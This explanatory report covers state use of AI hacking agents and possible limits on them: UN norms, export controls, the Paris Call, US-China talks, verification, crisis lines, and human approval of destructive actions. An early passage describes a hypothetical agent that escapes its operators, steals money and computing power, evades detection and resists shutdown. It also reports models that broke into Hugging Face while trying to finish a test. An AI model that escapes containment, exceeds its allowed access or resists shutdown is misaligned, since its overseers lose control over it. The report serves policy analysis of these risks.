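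The institute's researchers are more worried about an accident that affects nuclear command systems during a crisis, when leaders may have only minutes to find out what happened, than about deliberate war, which they don't expect these agents to make states more willing to start. The worry about an accident is sound because it assumes only that operations against military networks will increase and that the tools will sometimes behave unpredictably. The present risk is probably low, at least in the United States, where much of the nuclear command equipment is old and has few outside connections. The risk will grow if modernisation adds more connections.

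The researchers' most speculative scenario is an agent that escapes its operators and supports itself by stealing money and computing power. It would need a steady supply of AI chips, and it would have to avoid detection and resist its makers' attempts to shut it down. The researchers expect that early agents might soon run out of resources. The models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to finish a test, so that case is good evidence that containment can fail but weak evidence that an agent could survive on its own. Whether or not agents can survive independently, governments need a tested way to shut down an attacking one, since an ordinary mistake could lead it to break into the wrong country's networks.

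## What agreements or rules could limit the race?

Governments have agreed on several rules about hacking, but most are voluntary and none limits how many exploits or attacking agents a state may hold. Such a limit would be almost impossible to enforce because software is easy to copy and hide. Rules about how states use their tools are easier to check because hospital staff, for example, notice when their computers stop working.

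### The UN norms of 2015

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in computer networks. The UN General Assembly then called on all its members to follow them. Under these norms, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. They should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law.

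The reporting norm is loose enough that both Washington and Beijing can claim to follow it. It doesn't forbid an agency from withholding a flaw, which the American review board can allow. It also doesn't specify who should be told about a flaw first, and under China's rules that is often the state. Outsiders would struggle to notice a breach because they don't know which flaws an agency has withheld.

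Damage to infrastructure is much more visible. The General Assembly adopted its resolution on 23 December 2015, the same day as the attack on Ukraine's power grid. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, although a Russian expert had helped to write the norm. The norm covers only intentional damage, so a state could break into a rival's power grid, keep its access for years and still claim to have followed the norm.

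Supporters of the norms can reply that a broken rule is still useful, because other governments can condemn the offender for breaking a standard it accepted. But this pressure works slowly at best, as hackers caused another blackout in Ukraine a year later.

A UN working group open to every member state finished its work in July 2025 by agreeing to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The forum has no inspectors, and it decides by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. Consensus also makes it easier for the United States, China and Russia to take part, since none of them can be outvoted.

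### Controls on selling hacking tools

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to curb the misuse of commercial hacking tools, including spyware. Under its voluntary code of practice, from April 2025, governments should regulate their own use of these tools, buy from responsible suppliers and act against companies that enable abuse. More than 20 governments, mostly European, backed the code at first. China and Russia did not, nor did Israel, where several leading spyware companies began.

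Breaches of the code usually come to light when researchers find spyware on a victim's phone. AI could make the code less relevant, because a government whose own models find and exploit flaws has less need for outside suppliers. But many governments still depend on them, and the worst suppliers could lose some of their best customers because of the code.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members, then 41, extended these controls to software for creating or controlling "intrusion software", which roughly means programs that get past a computer's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions. They wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. Each member enforces the controls through its own export licences,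 but an exporter can evade the controls by sending a file over the internet.

The controls threatened defensive research because they also covered the technical knowledge needed to develop such programs. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds the missing check in the image library from the earlier example and builds a file that takes over the program to prove the flaw is serious. Sending an explanation of how the file works to the library's volunteer maintainer in Germany could count as an export.

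When the US government proposed its version of the controls in May 2015, security companies objected that researchers might need a licence to report a flaw abroad or discuss one with a foreign colleague. That September, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal complications. The government dropped the proposal and renegotiated the controls. Katie Moussouris, who later criticised Gold Eagle, was one of its technical advisers. In December 2017, the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response from the controls.

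The exemptions removed much of the danger to researchers, but members took four years to agree on them. The controls still have large gaps. China is not a member, and the controls generally exempt software that anyone can freely download, which would include many of the free programs that coordinate attacking agents.

### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, is mainly about the companies that develop frontier models. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies and says that others may still join. The list published the next day in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine governments, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States,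 China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

The signatories commit to a common framework for testing models, with particular attention to dangerous misuse, including hacking. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers also promise to maintain ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate". The wording on alerts is weaker, as the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

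An outside evaluator or an employee could reveal a broken promise, and the declaration commits governments to providing confidential channels for whistleblowers. Once companies had begun to publish test results, outsiders would also notice if any were missing. The French AI safety group CeSIA objects that the declaration lacks effective enforcement. The declaration also sets no shared limit on how dangerous a model may be. Comparable test results could help governments agree on such a limit later, but the declaration does not require them to.

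The Paris Call contains no promise about what governments do with the models, which is the bigger gap for state hacking. A company could keep every commitment in the Paris Call and still help an intelligence agency break into foreign networks.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements as the suggested starting points. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods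 to evaluate and verify risks.

This is still an appeal, so it binds no state. A year is also very short for the UN, whose last working group on cyber security took more than four years and produced a forum with no enforcement power. Countries could start sooner by reporting near misses, which doesn't require a treaty. OpenAI, for example, disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face within weeks, but an intelligence agency would be much less willing to report a similar mistake.

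### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In early September, Washington reportedly wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and it had also suggested asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information (The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*).

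The leaders' September summit in Washington produced less specific commitments. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. In November, Bessent said they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

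After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control and both countries to coordinate on its safety risks, but does not mention an agreement about military decisions. Bessent may have described an informal understanding as an agreement, or Beijing may have chosen not to publicise the agreement. Without a published text, neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking any agreement they made.

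Even as Bessent describes it, the agreement would not cover most hacking, because breaking into a ministry's email is not a major military operation. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was also reluctant in September to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead. Former American officials told Chow that the talks are still worthwhile because they give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Beijing therefore has a reason to reveal as little as possible in them.

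### Why nobody can count the weapons

Nuclear treaties work partly because missiles are large, expensive and hard to move secretly. Under New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year.

Suppose a cyber treaty allowed the same number, and a state hid its undeclared exploits on one of 10,000 government computers. The chance of inspecting the right machine in a year would be

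18 ÷ 10,000 = 0.18%

Even that is too optimistic, because the state could move the files in seconds when the inspectors arrived, or keep a copy abroad.

A declared stockpile would be no easier to check. If a state let inspectors examine its exploits, the inspectors' government could patch the flaws and make the exploits useless. The state could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each exploit, a short code calculated from the file that doesn't reveal its contents. The fingerprint could later prove that the state had held a particular exploit on a certain date, but not that it held no others or had deleted every copy.

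Counting AI models would not help much either. The model that took over AISI's hardest test network also writes ordinary software, and its hacking ability depends partly on its safeguards, instructions and tools. Inspectors could find the huge data centres where companies train such models, but two ordinary AI servers in a locked room could be enough to run one.

A treaty could not simply ban attacking agents, because defenders use the same agents to test their own networks. CERT-EU's agents, for example, found and exploited flaws so that maintainers could repair them. The difference between a test and an attack is whether the owner gave permission, and an inspector can't tell that from the code.

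### Sharing repairs for common code

States could agree to send repairs for widely used open-source software to its maintainers. No government has formally promised a rival that it will do this, but experts interviewed by Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* think the United States and China could cooperate on shared vulnerabilities. They could begin without trusting each other, because each would gain from the other's repairs, as in the payoff table for shared searching.

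The obvious way to cheat is to report the dull flaws and keep the useful ones. Cheating gains less if the two sides find the same flaws. Suppose American and Chinese searchers both find the same 100 flaws, and each side secretly keeps ten. If they choose independently, the expected number that both keep is

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

At least one side reports the other 99. But if both sides keep the ten most useful flaws, all ten stay open. Shared repair would therefore be much more reliable at reducing the number of flaws criminals can use than at disarming an intelligence agency.

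Maintainers would also have reason to fear that a state's patch might contain a back door. In 2024 XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, was found to contain one, hidden by a developer who had spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust. But a patch for one flaw can be very small. The volunteer who maintains the image library can read a one-line patch, test it against the file that triggers the flaw, or write a new patch without using the state's code.

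China's reporting rules would obstruct a joint database of unpublished flaws, but not a report sent directly to a foreign maintainer.

### Crisis lines

A crisis line lets one government warn another about an accident or ask about a suspected attack. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on one for cyber incidents, and the UN has run a directory of national contacts since 2024. The planned US–Chinese channel would cover AI incidents, but officials have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

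A government would notice quickly if nobody answered. Calls on military lines have gone unanswered before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The other government might also lie, or stay silent to protect a secret operation.

However, a warning can include something the other side can check. If an American agent entered a Chinese hospital's network by mistake, as in the earlier example, Washington could name the servers the agent was using and promise that all its activity would stop within ten minutes. If it did stop, the hospital's defenders would have some evidence that the warning was honest, though they would still need to look for anything left behind. The warning would reveal an American operation, but that may be worth it if Chinese officials would otherwise think an attack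 had begun.

### Human approval before destructive action

A state could require a named person to approve any action that deletes data, disables equipment or cuts off a service. Cyber Command's AI chief has promised to keep people involved, and Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting suggests some support from both presidents. Other countries couldn't tell from the effects of an attack whether anyone had approved it, but the state's own auditors could check, provided each destructive command required an approval code that the AI agent couldn't create and left a record that it couldn't alter.

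A review would add little time to a planned attack, though military planners may object that it is too slow. A 15-minute review would have added less than 2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on AISI's hardest test network. Live defence is more urgent, but the rule could still let agents block an address on their own network without waiting for review.

A more serious danger is that the reviewer approves whatever the agent recommends. In Microsoft's trial, analysts missed far more malicious emails when an agent had wrongly labelled them safe. The reviewer should therefore see evidence about the target before seeing the agent's recommendation, and should receive few enough requests to study each one.

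### Nuclear command and hospitals

States could also promise to keep AI agents out of networks where a mistake would be especially dangerous. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres went further before the Security Council, calling the possible integration of AI with nuclear command "a recipe for catastrophe". Neither statement rules out sending an AI agent to spy on a rival's nuclear command system.

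Intelligence agencies would resist a ban on all spying on nuclear command systems, because they want warning of a nuclear attack. A narrower promise would ban only the use of autonomous agents and still allow other ways of spying on these systems. If defenders found an intruder, the speed and pattern of its actions might show whether a machine was in control, though not with certainty. It would also be hard to define which systems the promise covers, because some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and states keep the details secret.

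Hospitals have less reason to keep their computers secret, and international humanitarian law already protects hospitals in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a "digital emblem", a machine-readable equivalent of the red cross on a hospital roof. An agent that reached a rented server could check for the emblem and leave if it found one, even if the server's address did not show that a hospital was using it. Cryptographic signatures would make it harder for a military unit to falsely mark its own computers with the emblem.

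The emblem could also help criminals find hospitals, but many hospitals are already easy to find. It would restrain only those who chose to respect it, and a ransomware gang would ignore it. A government could still test its own AI agents on a practice network that includes hospital systems marked with the emblem, and refuse to use any agent that did not leave those systems alone.
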